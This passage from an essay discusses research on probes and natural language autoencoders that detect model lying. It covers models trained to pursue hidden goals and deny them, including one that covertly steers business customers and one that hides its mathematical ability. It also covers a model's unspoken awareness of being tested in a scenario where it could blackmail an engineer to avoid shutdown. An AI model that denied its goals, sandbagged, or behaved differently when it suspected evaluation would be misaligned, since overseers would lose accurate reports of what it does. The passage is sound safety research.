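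### The same denial from two models

Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid defining deception and look for "knowing falsehoods", statements that a model believes to be false. For their purposes, a model believes something if any of these conditions holds:

- The conversation contains clear evidence for it.
- The model asserts it in a neutral setting, and only some pressure or incentive leads it to assert the opposite.
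- The model did well in training that it could not have done well in without taking it to be true.

A knowing falsehood can therefore be a true statement, if the model wrongly believes it to be false.

Reading the conversation is not enough to settle some of these cases. In one experiment, researchers asked a model the same multiple-choice question ten times and kept the question only if the model gave the same answer every time. They then added a hint that could lead it to a different answer. In all but the smaller models, their best kind of probe almost perfectly distinguished answers that followed the hint from answers that did not.

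They also tested eight versions of a language model, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and to deny having it. Two versions could deny the same goal in transcripts of the same form when only one of them was lying. In one such comparison, a probe separated the true denials from the false ones with an AUROC of 99.5%. For five of the eight versions, the probes scored between 90.4% and 99.7% at distinguishing false denials of the version's own goal from true denials of other goals. The scores for the other three were 81%, 83% and 63%.

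Much of this result can be stated without representational language. When a model denies having a goal, its activations differ depending on whether it was trained to pursue that goal, and the difference resembles the one between true and false answers in ordinary conversations. But the probes were not trained on hidden goals, so the resemblance needs explaining. The natural explanation is that the model treats denials of a goal it was trained to pursue as false, as it does false answers in ordinary conversations.

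An eliminativist could appeal to a disposition instead. When the researchers asked the model whether it had answered truthfully, they also measured how likely it was to say "No" rather than "Yes". This measure separated true denials from false ones about as well as the best kind of probe did, with a median AUROC of 91.3% compared with the probe's 90.8%. Perhaps the two kinds of falsehood share only a state that makes the model more likely to admit that it answered untruthfully. That would explain the results, but it would be a rather thin account of belief, because a belief in a hidden goal should also affect the model's advice and plans, and these effects may not follow from a tendency to answer "No".

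### When the correlation breaks

For many purposes, a monitor needs only a reliable correlate of lying. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) even defines a lie without mentioning internal states. A reply counts as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and answered incorrectly about a statement it otherwise judges correctly. A probe that detected such replies would be useful whether or not the activations had representational content.

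But a correlate can fail in new conditions, as the early probes did with negations. The paper therefore also tests its probes on other types of lie. When a correlation fails, it helps to know why it held before. A falling barometer usually means bad weather is coming, but not in the cabin of a climbing aircraft. Someone who knows that the instrument responds to air pressure can tell when to ignore it, without deciding whether it represents the weather. Similarly, monitoring a network takes more than a correlation, but causal knowledge may be enough.

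Content seems to matter more for judging whether a monitor has failed at all. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one of their eight models to steer business customers who asked about renting computer chips towards a fictional company called Bird Labs. With free users, it behaved like the original model. The probe's AUROC for denials of this goal was 99.7% with business customers but 75% with free users. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 2% of honest answers, the probe caught 94% of the false denials to business customers and flagged 2% of the denials to free users.

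The probe missed nearly every case among free users if its job was to detect models trained to promote Bird Labs, but it may have made no mistake if its job was to detect knowing falsehoods. The researchers suggest that the model adopts a different persona with free users, one that in a sense "believes" it has no hidden goal. Herrmann and Levinstein's use condition gives some independent support for this, because the goal didn't guide the model's behaviour towards those users. Testing the model as a free user would still be a poor way for a company to find out what it might do to the company's business customers.

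The model that scored 63%, which had learned to hide its mathematical ability, is a less convincing case. The researchers argue that the probe was working and that the model did not necessarily believe it had this goal. They compared the probe with another tool for reading activations, and found that the probe's AUROC rose to 93% when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. But the example also put evidence of the goal into the conversation, which made the case more like those the probe was trained on. The improvement may therefore show only that the probe works better on familiar kinds of falsehood.

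If researchers can explain any failure of a probe by saying that the model lacked the belief, no result will count against the probe. They need evidence of the belief that does not come from the probe, such as whether the supposed goal affects what the model does. Researchers who use the neutral vocabulary avoid this excuse, but only because they don't specify what the probe was supposed to detect.

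### Turning activations into text

An eliminativist can easily treat a probe's score as a correlate, but natural language autoencoders describe activations in sentences that often attribute thoughts to the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the method, gives an example from a test in which Claude could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude did not do so or mention any suspicion, but a description of its activations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

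Such descriptions contained signs that Claude was aware of being tested in 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the figure was 16%, although Claude never mentioned being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that in such cases Claude "believed, but did not say" that it was being evaluated.

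Šekrst and Geld object that the training rewards descriptions for identifying an activation, not for explaining what it does. Suppose a description mentions words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the words alone are enough to rebuild the activation, the description could score just as well even if the claim about softening bad news were false.

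*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports an experiment that supports the objection for one publicly released autoencoder. The true description of an activation beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But it beat fluent descriptions that differed from it by one false claim only 60.2% of the time, where chance is 50%. With a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, this is weak evidence of any ability to exclude the false claim. These claims were about the conversation, so anyone can check them by reading it. Claims about what the model is thinking would probably be harder to verify.

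An inaccurate description may still be useful. According to *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), the usual training makes descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also adds more details that the context doesn't support. An auditor needs only a good lead, which can come from a description that is partly wrong. When Anthropic had an auditor look for the hidden motivation of a deliberately misaligned model, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder, compared with less than 3% with other tools.

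Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supported their claim about testing with interventions as well as descriptions. They made the prompts more realistic and steered the model towards and away from awareness of being tested, and the signs of awareness in the descriptions changed as expected. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that only tracked how artificial a prompt looked would have changed in the same way.

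The two hypotheses make different predictions. Suppose a real user writes a clumsy, artificial-looking request and then proves that it is real. If the state is a belief about being tested, it was mistaken and should change once the model has the proof, whereas if it tracks artificiality, it was correct and should stay the same, since the request looks as artificial as before. An eliminativist could run this experiment and describe the result in causal terms. But the idea of a mistaken belief suggests the experiment and explains why the proof should matter.

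Other ways of turning activations into text assume less about content. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) reconstruct the text that produced an activation, then have a separate model answer questions about the reconstruction. The only content this assumes is the meaning of the original text. Their method outperformed the strongest earlier method by up to 17.1 percentage points at recovering the gist of the text and up to 9.3 at recovering details. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) checks whether each claim in a description is true of the activation, but does not claim that passing this check shows that the description explains the model's later computation or connects the activation with the world.

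Researchers can describe the same tool in representational or dispositional terms. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present the Jacobian lens as a way of reading out "the concepts that a model represents". A Jacobian records how a small change in each activation would affect later values, and the lens averages Jacobians over many positions in text. Barez and colleagues list the same tool in their survey under the heading "Decoding Computational Dispositions". Their description is closer to what the lens measures, but the lens produces the same words under either description.

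Lindsey reports that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes it more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that read activations. Anthropic has used natural language autoencoders to audit models before release, but considers them too expensive for large-scale monitoring during training, and tries to confirm their descriptions by other methods before fully trusting them. A monitor built on such a tool can be useful if its descriptions reliably accompany bad behaviour, even if some of them are false. But an investigator who uses a description to explain why a model misbehaved needs it to be true, and has to check it by changing the activations it describes and observing what the model does.
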